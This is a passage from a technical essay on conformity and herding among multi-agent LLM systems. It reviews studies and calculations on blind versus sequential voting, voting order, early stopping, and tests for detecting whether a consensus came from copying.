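On the other two sets, agents' answers became more alike, with little effect on the group's verdict. For GPT-OSS 120B on Who&When, others' opinions helped individual agents more than the group. The share of individual votes that were exactly right rose from 20% to 36%, but the group's accuracy rose by less than two points.

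Letting the agents question each other before voting didn't solve the problem. It reduced unanimity in eight of the nine combinations, but on TradingAgents the verdicts were still 17 to 35 points less accurate than those based on private reports. On RehabTeam, questioning lowered accuracy by a further 13 to 16 points, as agents ended up blaming parts that had worked properly.

All the agents read the reports at the same time and then voted once, so this is still not a sequential vote. None of the experiments in this section compares how often the same agents reach a wrong majority on factual questions when they vote one after another with how often they do so when they vote blind.

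### Groups whose members can change their votes

In many AI systems, agents can revise their answers after seeing what others think, so a group can correct an early mistake. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) tested whether groups do this. They had groups of fifty agents choose between two opposing opinions, such as support for renewable energy or for fossil fuels. They repeatedly picked one agent at random, told it what all the others currently supported, and asked which opinion it supported. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds.

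Let m be the share of agents supporting the first opinion minus the share supporting the second. For almost all of the nine models and one hundred pairs of opinions, the probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed the curve

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\left[1+\tanh \beta(m+h)\right]$$

Here β measures how strongly agents follow the majority, and h measures the model's own preference. When h is zero, this is the curve Hisakado and Mori used for copiers who respond gradually to a lead, with λ = 2β.

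A majority against the model's own preference can last if β is above 1 and h is smaller than

$$h_c = s - \frac{1}{2\beta}\ln\frac{1+s}{1-s}, \qquad s=\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}$$

For β = 2, this limit is 0.27. An agent with a preference of that strength would choose its favoured opinion 74% of the time when the others were evenly split, yet a large group of such agents could still just barely stay stuck on the other opinion. For β = 3, the 74% rises to 93%. Knowing how a model behaves at an even split is therefore not enough to rule out a lasting majority against its preference.

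More than 60% of the opinion pairs were below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 60% for a Gemini model and 30% for a ChatGPT model. De Marzo and colleagues tested the prediction by starting groups with about 95% of agents on the side the model didn't favour. Groups below the limit mostly stayed on that side, and groups above it returned to the favoured side.

However, with Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions about how to define gender, groups that began evenly split always moved to the side the model favoured. Some groups still did so when 70% of their agents began on the other side, but almost none did when 90% began there. A temporary push had the same effect. When 35 agents that never changed their opinion joined a group of fifty and later left, the group stayed on the side they had pushed it to. On energy, even 225 such agents moved the group only while they were present.

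These opinions have no correct answers, so h measures preference, not accuracy. If the same curve holds for factual questions, a group that starts from independent blind answers will rarely begin with a large majority for the wrong answer, though it easily could on a question where the agents share an error.

How quickly a group agrees also depends on how many others each agent can see. Han and colleagues arranged seven agents in a ring and had them judge 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had already checked. Each agent saw the verdicts of two to six others, and the group stopped when everyone agreed or after ten rounds. In most versions a formula combined the verdicts, but in one the agents read their neighbours' views and decided for themselves.

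In that version, GPT-4o groups took 6.9 rounds to agree and were 71% accurate when each agent saw two others, compared with 5.0 rounds and 76% when each saw all six. GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.3 show the same pattern. The standard errors are again large, so the gain in accuracy could be chance. Han and colleagues warn that denser connections increase the risk of agreeing confidently on a wrong verdict. If that happened here, other verdicts must have improved enough to offset it, because average accuracy didn't fall.

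Averages like these can hide how many correct majorities a discussion overturns and how many wrong ones it corrects. With hidden votes, the four-model group tested by Tian and colleagues answered 25 of the 198 science questions wrongly. On 16 of those 25, at least one agent had the right answer, and on 5 of the 16, at least two did. A majority of four agents is three, so the group lost a correct majority on at most 5 of the 198 questions, or 2.5%.

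Tian and colleagues also describe a case where the group corrected an early mistake. Claude Sonnet 4 first calculated the distance to a quasar as 6 billion parsecs, then noticed that the answers so far disagreed, with one at 6 and another at 9. This prompted it to redo the calculation, and it got 8, the right answer, which three of the four agents finally chose. If the second agent had copied the first, there would have been no disagreement to notice.

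On another question, only Claude answered correctly, but the group chose one of the three wrong answers because the explanation for it seemed more thorough. The group scored 87.4% on these questions, compared with 85.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone, a difference small enough to be chance. Hashemi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Andrea Wynn, Harsh Satija and Gillian Hadfield in which debate made other groups of agents less accurate because they abandoned correct answers.

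### Whether more capable models herd less

The song experiment and the loan experiment seem to give conflicting results on whether more capable models copy more. Hashemi and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the capability index stayed closer to their blind choices, with a rank correlation of −0.85 between score and divergence under strong influence. Bajaj and colleagues conclude that larger models copy more, because the agents in their experiment almost always agreed and rarely corrected each other.

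Much of the conflict comes from differences in how the studies measured the effect. Hashemi and colleagues compared each model's choices with its own blind choices. Bajaj and colleagues don't report how often their agents would have agreed without seeing each other's answers, and four copies of a good model may agree on most loan applications anyway. Comparing different orders avoids this problem, because the agents are the same in every order. The effect of order was much smaller for the large Llama model (21.7 points) than for the small one (59 points), which is consistent with the song experiment. But this effect may include more than copying, since changing the order also changes which role makes the final decision.

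The two studies also used different kinds of models. All three in the loan experiment date from 2024 and answer without reasoning first. In the song experiment, the largest gap was between models that reason first and models that don't. Under strong influence, those that don't moved 3.2 times as far from their blind choices as those that do. Higher scores also went with less herding within each group, but the groups had only five and eight models, so that could be chance.

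A model's size alone is a poor predictor of how closely it stays to its blind choices. GPT-5 stayed much closer than GPT-5 nano did, and so did GPT-4o compared with GPT-4o mini, but Gemma 3 12B stayed closer than Gemma 3 27B. Hussain and Nielbo, who tested single agents, also found no effect of size on conformity.

The kind of information agents see may matter too. The song agents saw only numbers, while the loan agents read full explanations. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that larger models write more convincing explanations, which later agents find harder to reject, but they didn't test this. The failure study gives this idea some indirect support. Its agents also read written opinions, and all three of its models reason before answering. On TradingAgents, GPT-OSS 120B lost 49 points of accuracy, compared with 12.7 for GPT-OSS 20B, and ended up less accurate than the smaller model. Unanimity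 also rose more with the larger model on all three sets of failures.

I think capability protects agents fairly well against bare vote counts, but nobody has shown that it protects them against other agents' arguments. None of these group studies tested the leading models of late 2026, so even the protection against vote counts may not extend to them.

A more capable group can also copy more and still be wrong less often. Suppose one group has a blind accuracy of 0.6 and casts half its votes by copying, while another has a blind accuracy of 0.9 and casts 80% of its votes by copying. If both groups are large and their agents use their own judgement at ties, the earlier formula gives a lasting wrong majority 34% of the time for the first group and 8% of the time for the second. But when the second group is wrong, 82% of its votes are for the wrong answer, compared with 70% for the first.

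## Choosing who answers first and what each agent sees

If agents would exchange only their answers, the best default is to have them vote without seeing each other's answers, then count the votes. Whoever counts the votes already has every answer, so showing the answers to the agents adds no information and may lead them to copy others instead of using their own judgement.

### When seeing other agents is worth the risk

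*Everyone Contributes!* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) tested small models in chains of three. Each model read earlier output before answering, and the last model's answer counted as the group's. Three copies of Qwen3-8B in such a chain solved 74% to 77% of a set of school maths problems, while one copy alone solved 89%. A chain of three different models solved 77% to 79%, compared with 84% for a majority vote by models of the same combined size. On general knowledge questions, the mixed chain and the majority vote were about equal. The prompts may have differed between these tests, which could explain part of the gap. After reinforcement learning that rewarded the models for cooperating, the mixed chain solved 93% to 96% of the maths problems.

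Exchange can help without training when agents hold different evidence, or when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a long contract contains one clause that lets the tenant leave early, and each of fifteen agents has a 30% chance of finding it. Agents that don't find it answer that the tenant can't leave early. A blind majority is right only 5% of the time. But at least one agent finds the clause 99.5% of the time, and if it shows the others the text and they all recognise what it means, the group gets the right answer.

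This depends on how well the agents check each other's claims. Suppose the contract has no such clause, and each agent has a 5% chance of misreading some other clause as permission to leave. At least one of the fifteen will then make a false claim 54% of the time. If the others accept whatever they are shown, the group will wrongly conclude that the contract allows leaving.

### How many agents should answer blind

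Even if later agents have to see earlier answers, the group can collect some blind votes first. In the running example with a copying share of 0.8, a vote that is open from the start ends in a lasting wrong majority about 28% of the time. If the first eleven agents vote blind instead, they produce a wrong majority 7.8% of the time. Later votes occasionally change the result in either direction, since a wrong lead of one vote has a 16% chance of disappearing and a right lead of one has a 6% chance. Summed over every possible lead, the chance of a lasting wrong majority is 7.4%.

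| Blind votes at the start | Blind majority is wrong | Lasting wrong majority after the open vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 28% |
| 5 | 16% | 15% |
| 11 | 8% | 7% |
| 21 | 3% | 3% |

The two columns are nearly the same because the later agents mostly confirm the blind result. If only half the later votes are copied, the later agents correct a few more mistakes, and eleven blind votes reduce the risk from 19% to 6%. Even then, the later agents would be more useful if they voted blind too.

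In related work from economics, Sgroi (2002), in *Optimizing Information in the Herd*, studies people who choose one after another and calls those who have to decide early "guinea pigs". Sgroi considers the use of guinea pigs both by a planner concerned with social welfare and by a firm selling a product, and suggests that firms' promotions may be an attempt to overcome herding.

Guinea pigs, who choose without seeing anyone else's choice, help those who choose later but can't learn from others themselves. Suppose fifty people each have a choice to make. Some decide alone, each with a 70% chance of being right, and the rest copy that group's majority. The average number of right choices is highest, at about 44, when thirteen people decide alone. It is 35 if everyone decides alone or if everyone copies the first person. In a vote where only the verdict matters, no agent loses by not seeing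 the others' choices, so every agent can be a guinea pig.

A planner could also let agents see earlier choices but tell them to lean against whichever answer is ahead. *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation* shows that, under a condition on the agents' private evidence, a planner who cares about later agents would want this. The more likely an answer looks, the more strongly agents should lean against it, because their choices then reveal more of their own evidence. This would be hard to get right with AI agents, since prompts against conformity also make them reject correct majorities.

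### Showing evidence instead of votes

When agents do need to see something, a running tally is the riskiest thing to show, because they can see which answer is ahead but have nothing to check. Showing only the last few votes can keep a group from getting permanently stuck, but it helps little in a short vote.

An agent that reports "Clause 12 allows the tenant to leave, and I'm 90% sure" has passed on a conclusion, even though it cites a clause. To pass on the evidence, it would have to send the text of clause 12 and any exceptions elsewhere in the contract. The next agent could then disagree about what the text means. If ten agents quote clause 12, they have still supplied only one piece of evidence, but if they send ten confident conclusions, the next agent can easily mistake them for ten separate reasons.

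Even when agents share evidence, counting their votes can waste some of it. Suppose five agents each have one independent piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. They vote in sequence, and each passes its evidence to all the later agents. If the first two pieces favour yes, the first three agents all vote yes whatever the third piece shows, so yes wins the majority even if the last three pieces all favour no. The majority verdict is right 81.9% of the time, the same as if the agents had seen only each other's votes. The fifth agent, which has all five pieces, is right 83.7% of the time. So if agents pool their evidence, it is better to have someone judge all of it at the end than to count the votes cast along the way.

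Showing agents more of the earlier outputs isn't always better either. Liang and colleagues ran their trained chain of three models in all six orders, once with each model reading only the previous output and once with each reading all earlier outputs. Averaged over the orders, accuracy on general knowledge was 68% with one output and 65% with all of them, while accuracy on maths was about 84% both ways. The differences are small, but reading everything used more tokens and brought no clear gain. The models had no private documents to share, so these results are weak evidence about agents that do.

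### Where to put the strongest agent

Agents often differ in ability, so the order can affect the verdict. Alpern and Chen (2021), in *Optimizing Voting Order on Sequential Juries*, study jurors who know each other's abilities and see all earlier votes. Each juror receives evidence of varying strength and votes for the answer it thinks more likely, and the majority decides. A juror's ability a lies between 0 and 1, and a juror voting alone is right with probability

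$$\frac12+\frac a4$$

For three jurors, Alpern and Chen prove that the best voting order is always the juror of middle ability first, then the strongest, then the weakest. If the strongest juror votes last, the other two may already have settled the verdict. If the strongest votes first, they have no earlier vote to rely on when their own evidence is almost neutral. The strongest should therefore vote second, after the better of the other two, because they may need to rely on that juror's vote.

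The table applies their formulas to three jurors who would be right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time alone.

| Procedure | Verdict is right |
|---|---|
| Middle, strongest, weakest | 71.3% |
| Weakest, strongest, middle | 70.3% |
| Strongest first, then the others in either order | 70.0% |
| Blind majority | 67.3% |
| Weakest, middle, strongest | 65.4% |
| Middle, weakest, strongest | 60.0% |

In the last row, the weakest juror always copies the first, so the strongest never affects the verdict. Such copying can make the group less accurate when one juror improves. In one of Alpern and Chen's examples, the first juror goes from guessing to being right 52.5% of the time. The second juror, who is even weaker, starts to copy the first, and the group's accuracy falls from about 62% to 52.5%, although the third juror is right 72.5% of the time.

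Voting in sequence is more accurate than a blind majority vote here because the jurors' abilities are very unequal. Alpern and Chen prove that a blind vote is at least as accurate as a sequential one if each juror's ability is at least 6/7 of the next higher ability. They also prove that voting in the best order is at least as accurate as a blind vote if each ability is at least 4/3 of the next lower one. For three equal jurors who are each right 70% of the time, their formulas give an accuracy of 78.4% for a blind vote and 76.7% for a sequential one.

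Much of the advantage with unequal jurors comes from weak jurors deferring to strong ones, and blind votes can get the same benefit if strong jurors' votes count for more. In the table's example, the strongest juror's vote should outweigh the other two together, which gives 70.0% accuracy. The best voting order adds only 1.3 points. If jurors also reported how strong their evidence was, someone combining the blind reports correctly would do at least as well as any sequence.

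For larger juries, Alpern and Chen suggest starting with the middle juror, moving up to the strongest, and then going from the strongest remaining juror down to the weakest. In their simulation of five jurors with abilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, this order was right 77.0% of the time, compared with 75.5% from strongest to weakest, 71.5% from weakest to strongest, and 64.2% for the worst order. A blind majority would be right 72.7% of the time, or 75.6% with the best weights. Alpern and Chen conjecture that their order is always best, but have proved it only for three jurors.

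Dekel and Piccione remark that better-informed voters should go earlier, which seems to conflict with putting the strongest juror second. But their voters want the group's verdict to be right, while Alpern and Chen's want their own votes to be right. Putting the best-informed voter first hurts the group only when it makes the others copy. Suppose three voters have evidence that is right 70%, 65% and 65% of the time, and the best one goes first. If each wants its own vote to be right, the other two copy the first, and the group is right 70% of the time. If they care about the verdict, they can follow their own evidence, and the majority is right 74.1% of the time.

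Dekel and Piccione's remark also applies only when evidence is either for or against and the voters can be fully ranked by how informative their evidence is. They add that one can easily construct examples where the best-informed voter shouldn't go first, and they doubt that any general rule exists.

If AI agents don't know each other's abilities and follow whichever answer is ahead, the strongest agent should go first, because the first answer usually wins. In the running example with a copying share of 0.8, giving the first vote to an agent that is right 90% of the time lowers the chance of a lasting wrong majority from 28% to 10%. Eleven ordinary agents voting blind still do better, at 7%.

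In a chain where the last answer is final, the strongest agent belongs near the end. In tests by Liang and colleagues, the four orders that ended with either of the two larger models scored 69% to 78% on general knowledge and 90% to 96% on maths. The two orders that ended with the smallest model scored 44% to 56% on general knowledge and 61% to 72% on maths. These results show the effect of a weak model making the final decision, so they don't apply to a vote where every answer counts equally.

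### Stopping a blind vote early

Blind agents can also answer one at a time, as long as nobody shows them the earlier answers. This makes it possible to stop once the result is certain. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EMS*, did this with nine models on five sets of questions. They stopped when the leading answer was further ahead of the second than the number of models still to vote:

$$m_1 > m_2 + (N-t)$$

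Here m₁ and m₂ are the votes for the two leading answers, N is the number of models, and t is the number that have voted so far. Average accuracy stayed at 87.0%, while the average number of models called fell from 9 to 5.84. With the models in random order, it fell to 6.32, so the stopping rule reduced calls far more than the ordering did. Using five random models instead lowered accuracy to 85.6%.

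Liu and colleagues call the models they consider most reliable first. They measure reliability by how often a model agreed with the group's final answer on similar questions, so a model that shares the group's mistakes counts as reliable. This should affect only the cost under their stopping rule, but under a looser rule the ordering could fill the early votes with models that make the same errors.

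Liu and colleagues report that on 7 of 198 hard science questions, stopping early gave a wrong answer that the full vote would have corrected. Under the rule, this can't happen if the models give the same answers in both counts. The models may have answered differently when asked again, or the program may not have followed the rule exactly. This is worth checking before relying on the method.

A looser stopping rule saves more votes. With independent votes that are each right 70% of the time, stopping as soon as one answer leads by three gives the right verdict 92.7% of the time, after an average of 6.4 votes. A fixed panel needs eleven votes for about the same accuracy. Extra votes help even less when agents share errors. In the 80/20 example, the same rule is right 79.6% of the time after about four votes on average, which is almost the 80% limit for a blind panel of any size.

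### Arranging a fifteen-agent review

Suppose fifteen agents review the lease question, all with the same documents and about the same ability. Any agent that can see the tally copies the leading answer 80% of the time, and uses its own judgement if there is a tie. The table shows how often the majority is right.

| Arrangement | Without shared errors | 80/20 example |
|---|---|---|
| Tally visible from the start | 72% | 72% |
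| Eleven blind votes, then four with the tally visible | 93% | 80% |
| Fifteen blind votes | 95% | 80% |

I would have all fifteen agents vote blind and quote the clauses they relied on. A program should count the votes. If calls are expensive, it can stop once either answer has eight votes. This never changes the verdict and takes 11.3 calls on average in the example without shared errors. Stopping early leaves the tally incomplete, which makes the result harder to examine afterwards.

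If a few agents quote a clause that the others missed, the next step is to send the clause, without the earlier votes, to new agents and hold a second blind vote. The original agents could vote again, but they may stick to their first answers if they can see them. If some agents have a much better record on similar questions, their votes should get more weight. There is no need to put the agents in a particular order.

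These choices don't correct errors the agents shared before the vote, which is why even fifteen blind votes reach only 80% in the 80/20 example. If all the agents misread clause 12 in the same way, neither changing the order nor showing them the clause again will help. Correcting the misreading requires an agent that reads the clause differently or evidence from outside the group.

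## Testing whether a finished consensus came from copying

Someone who receives a near-unanimous result often had no control over how the agents voted. Some checks for copying need only the tally, while others need logs, new votes or new evidence, so it makes sense to start with the tally.

### Reading the margin

When agents vote independently and are each right with probability q, the odds in a majority's favour depend only on its lead, as the first section explained. Written as a probability, Condorcet's formula for a lead of d votes is

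$$\frac{1}{1+\left(\frac{1-q}{q}\right)^d}$$

In an example from Sasahara and colleagues, fourteen agents with q = 0.7 split 8 to 6. The margin is two, so the majority is right 84.5% of the time. Before the votes are seen, the expected accuracy of a majority of fourteen such agents is 93.8%, so a narrow split is a good reason to trust the majority less.

List (2004), in *On the Significance of the Absolute Margin*, compares a vote of 12 to 0 with one of 507 to 493. The second majority is more likely to be right because its margin is 14 votes rather than 12. With q = 0.55, the probability that the majority is right is 92% for the first vote and 94% for the second.

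List also shows that the formula holds only if both answers are equally likely beforehand. If only 10% of similar contracts let the tenant leave early, an 8 to 6 vote for yes makes yes only 38% likely. The agents must also be equally good at recognising each answer. Suppose they vote yes 80% of the time when yes is right, but no only 60% of the time when no is right. Each yes vote then doubles the odds of yes and each no vote divides them by three, so the same 8 to 6 majority is right only 26% of the time.

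In the running example, the formula multiplies the odds by 7/3 for every agreeing vote, which is too much when agents copy. With a copying share of 0.8, agents go along with a right lead 94% of the time and with a wrong lead 86% of the time, so each agreeing vote should multiply the odds by only 0.94/0.86, or about 1.09. A dissenting vote still divides them by 7/3, because only agents using their own judgement dissent.

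We calculate that if agents use their own judgement at ties, a 48 to 2 majority is right 97% of the time when the copying share is 0.8, but only 54% of the time when it is 0.95. Someone who has only the tally can't know the copying share that precisely.

Even a small chance of copying limits how much unanimity can prove. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) imagine using a test that is wrong 30% of the time to check whether a Roman pot came from Britain. For one pot in a hundred, the test comes out positive 90% of the time wherever the pot was made. If every test is positive, the probability that the pot is British peaks at 95% after five tests and then falls towards 50%, because a long run of positives suggests that the pot is one of these exceptions. Gunn and colleagues see the same logic in an ancient Jewish rule that acquitted a defendant whom all the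 judges found guilty.

The same calculation applies to agents. Suppose there is a 1% chance that all of them copied the first one, and that otherwise they voted independently, each with probability q = 0.7 of being right. A unanimous answer is then most likely to be right with six agents, at 97%. With fifty agents, the probability falls to 70%.

If the group has voted on many earlier questions, Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often it split, with at least two votes on each side, to how often an independent panel would. Fourteen independent agents with q = 0.7 should split on 95% of questions. In simulations with correlated agents, the figure fell to 82.5% or 63%, depending on the strength of the correlation. Easy questions and unequal abilities can also reduce the number of splits, so the comparison has to allow for them. A remaining shortfall suggests that the votes were dependent,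 but it doesn't distinguish copying from shared errors.

### Reconstructing who saw what

One can make that distinction by using logs to list everything each agent could read when it voted, including tallies, other agents' answers, summaries and notes in a shared memory. The margin formula then applies only to votes that agents cast before seeing any of this. In the first section's example, where forty-five agents followed the majority of the first five, only the first five votes count.

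This test may leave very few votes. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) studied debates in which three agents speak in turn for four rounds. Only the first of the twelve answers in each debate is independent, so Xu and colleagues had to question each model separately to get its answer before the debate.

The final state of a shared record can also hide early dissent. Gupta (2026), in *Verification Pulses and the Cost of Escaping Wrong Consensus*, points out that a system can produce agreement by repeatedly overwriting dissent. If a shared memory keeps only the latest entries, reconstructing the vote requires the memory's earlier versions.

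### Asking the question again blind

If the logs are missing or leave too few votes, the next step is to ask the question again in new sessions, with the same wording and documents but none of the earlier answers. Eleven agents are enough to start. If the original tally was 48 to 2 and the new agents favor the same answer 8 to 3, copying probably inflated the original majority, though its answer may still be right. If they vote 11 to 0, either the question is easy or the agents share an error.

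A blind repeat is most informative when it contradicts the original verdict. In the 80/20 example with a copying share of 0.8, suppose one large group votes in sequence and another votes blind. When the two majorities disagree, the blind majority is right 86% of the time. When they agree, their answer is right 79% of the time, about the same as for a blind vote alone. Agreement makes it less likely that copying caused a mistake, but both groups may still share the same errors.

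Agreement between different models can be more reassuring. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has several independently trained models answer separately, then uses their most common answer to choose among candidate solutions. Its analysis predicts that success depends mainly on how little the models' errors overlap, so the blind repeat should use models that seldom make the same errors as the original agents.

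### Repeating the sequence in shuffled orders

Rerunning the whole vote in a different order shows whether the result depended on who went first. This takes more work than a small blind repeat, so it is mainly worth doing when the same procedure will be used again.

If fifty agents with q = 0.7 vote independently, the share of correct votes has a standard deviation of about 0.065 across runs. With a copying share of 0.8, it rises to about 0.36 by our calculation, because most runs end with around 94% correct votes and the rest with around 14%. We can measure this spread without knowing the right answer, since the share of yes votes varies by the same amount.

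When agents share errors but don't copy each other, the pattern is different. On a misleading question in the 80/20 example, about 10% of blind votes are correct, with a standard deviation of only 4 percentage points across runs, so the group gives the same wrong answer each time.

Large majorities for different answers across repeated runs point to copying. On a very hard question, independent agents may also produce different winners, but by small margins. If they are no better than chance, fifty of them will usually split somewhere between 25 to 25 and 32 to 18.

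A few reruns in shuffled order can fail to reveal copying. With a copying share of 0.8 and no shared errors, five runs all reach the same verdict about 20% of the time. That verdict is about 99% likely to be right, because each run is worth roughly one independent vote with 72% accuracy. But five runs of fifty agents use 250 answers to provide only as much evidence as about five blind answers.

Comparing verdicts question by question is also important. Xu and colleagues put two copies of a weaker model with one stronger model and changed only whether the stronger one spoke first or last. On about 45% of questions, the two models gave different answers alone and the debate adopted one of them. The debate adopted the stronger model's answer on 79.8% of these questions when that model spoke first and 58.8% when it spoke last. The order therefore changed the winning answer on at least about 9%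 of all questions, while average accuracy moved only from 68.8% to 66.4%.

The early effects of speaking order don't always last. *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) reports debates between a neutral, a Republican and a Democrat agent in all six speaking orders. The order shifted attitudes in the opening statements and first rounds, but by the closing remarks attitudes tended to be the same whether a neutral or an opinionated agent had spoken first. A test that shuffles the speaking order should therefore compare final verdicts.

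### Comparing reasons instead of counting votes

When the repeats give different answers, the agents' reasoning can help decide between them. The system in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* splits each agent's explanation into steps and merges steps that mean the same thing, forming a tree that branches wherever the explanations diverge. At each branch, another model reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each side, then picks the better-supported side. In one case, the model rejected a branch in which an agent had counted a person who wasn't in the problem.

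This helps with copied votes because it merges forty-eight restatements of one argument into a single branch. The model that compares the branches may still choose the popular one, so the paper's method trains it on examples where popularity is a poor guide. A simpler precaution is to hide how many agents support each branch.

With small Llama and Qwen models, the method was about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting, averaged over four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions. The table compares its accuracy on two sets of maths problems with that of a model that judged the explanations as a whole.

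| Problems | Majority was | Comparing branches | Judging whole explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | right | 97.3% | 89.6% |
| GSM8K | wrong, but a minority was right | 65.4% | 6.7% |
| AMC | right | 91.7% | 83.3% |
| AMC | wrong, but a minority was right | 81.8% | 72.7% |

The AMC figures in the third column match the fractions 11/12 and 9/11, so they may rest on very few problems. On GSM8K, the method overturns 2.7% of correct majorities. It therefore beats counting votes only if the majority is wrong and a minority is right on at least 4% of the questions where some agent has the right answer.

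The method has little to work with if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning or nobody proposes the right answer.

### Getting evidence from outside the group

When blind repeats keep giving the same answer and the decision is important, the next step is to get evidence that doesn't depend on the agents' judgement. This could be a test for code, a measurement for a physical claim, or a computer-checked proof for mathematics. For the lease, it could be a lawyer's reading of the clause. The lawyer should get the contract without the agents' verdict, because people also copy the answers they see.

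One such check can be more informative than many extra votes. In the 80/20 example, suppose an outside test is right 95% of the time and doesn't share the agents' errors. The chance that a large blind majority is right rises from 80% to 99% if the test agrees with it, and falls to 17% if the test disagrees.

If the agents will keep working from a shared record, the correction has to replace the old answers. Gupta models a record with sixteen entries, fourteen of them wrong. Each update replaces a random entry with the majority of three randomly drawn ones. A checker can pause the updates and write the correct value into randomly chosen entries, sometimes choosing the same one twice. After nine checks, the record still ends up entirely wrong 48% of the time, and it takes 23 checks to reduce this to 5%. Writing the correct value to all sixteen entries at once fixes the record.

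GPT-4.1 mini behaved much like the agents in this simple model. When two of the three reports it saw were wrong, it gave the wrong answer in 95 of 96 cases, which was reasonable because it had no other evidence. Adding a verified answer to a log as one more vote may therefore have no effect.

### Matching symptoms to causes

| What the checks show | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Blind votes favour the same answer by much less | Copying inflated the majority | Use the blind tally |
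| Blind votes favour the other answer | Copying spread an early mistake | Compare the reasons on both sides |
| Shuffled runs give large majorities for different answers | Copying | Replace the procedure with a blind vote |
| Blind votes are nearly even | A hard question | Look for new evidence |
| Every repeat gives a large majority for the same answer | An easy question or a shared error | Check outside the group |

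These are only likely causes, because copying and shared errors can occur together. On a misleading question in the 80/20 example, with a copying share of 0.8, there is about a two-in-three chance that all five shuffled runs will be wrong, so shuffling may not reveal the copying.

A supposedly blind repeat can also pass on a copied error. If the first agent wrote a summary of the contract and the new agents read that summary along with the contract, they have already seen the first agent's view.

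A copied error can also recur because the same agent always goes first. Suppose one model drafts every answer and misreads clause 12 each time, and the reviewers nearly always accept its draft. Nearly every run gives the same wrong verdict, which looks like an error all the agents share. Shuffling only the reviewers won't change that result. Finding the cause requires letting other agents go first and leaving the usual first agent out of the blind repeat.
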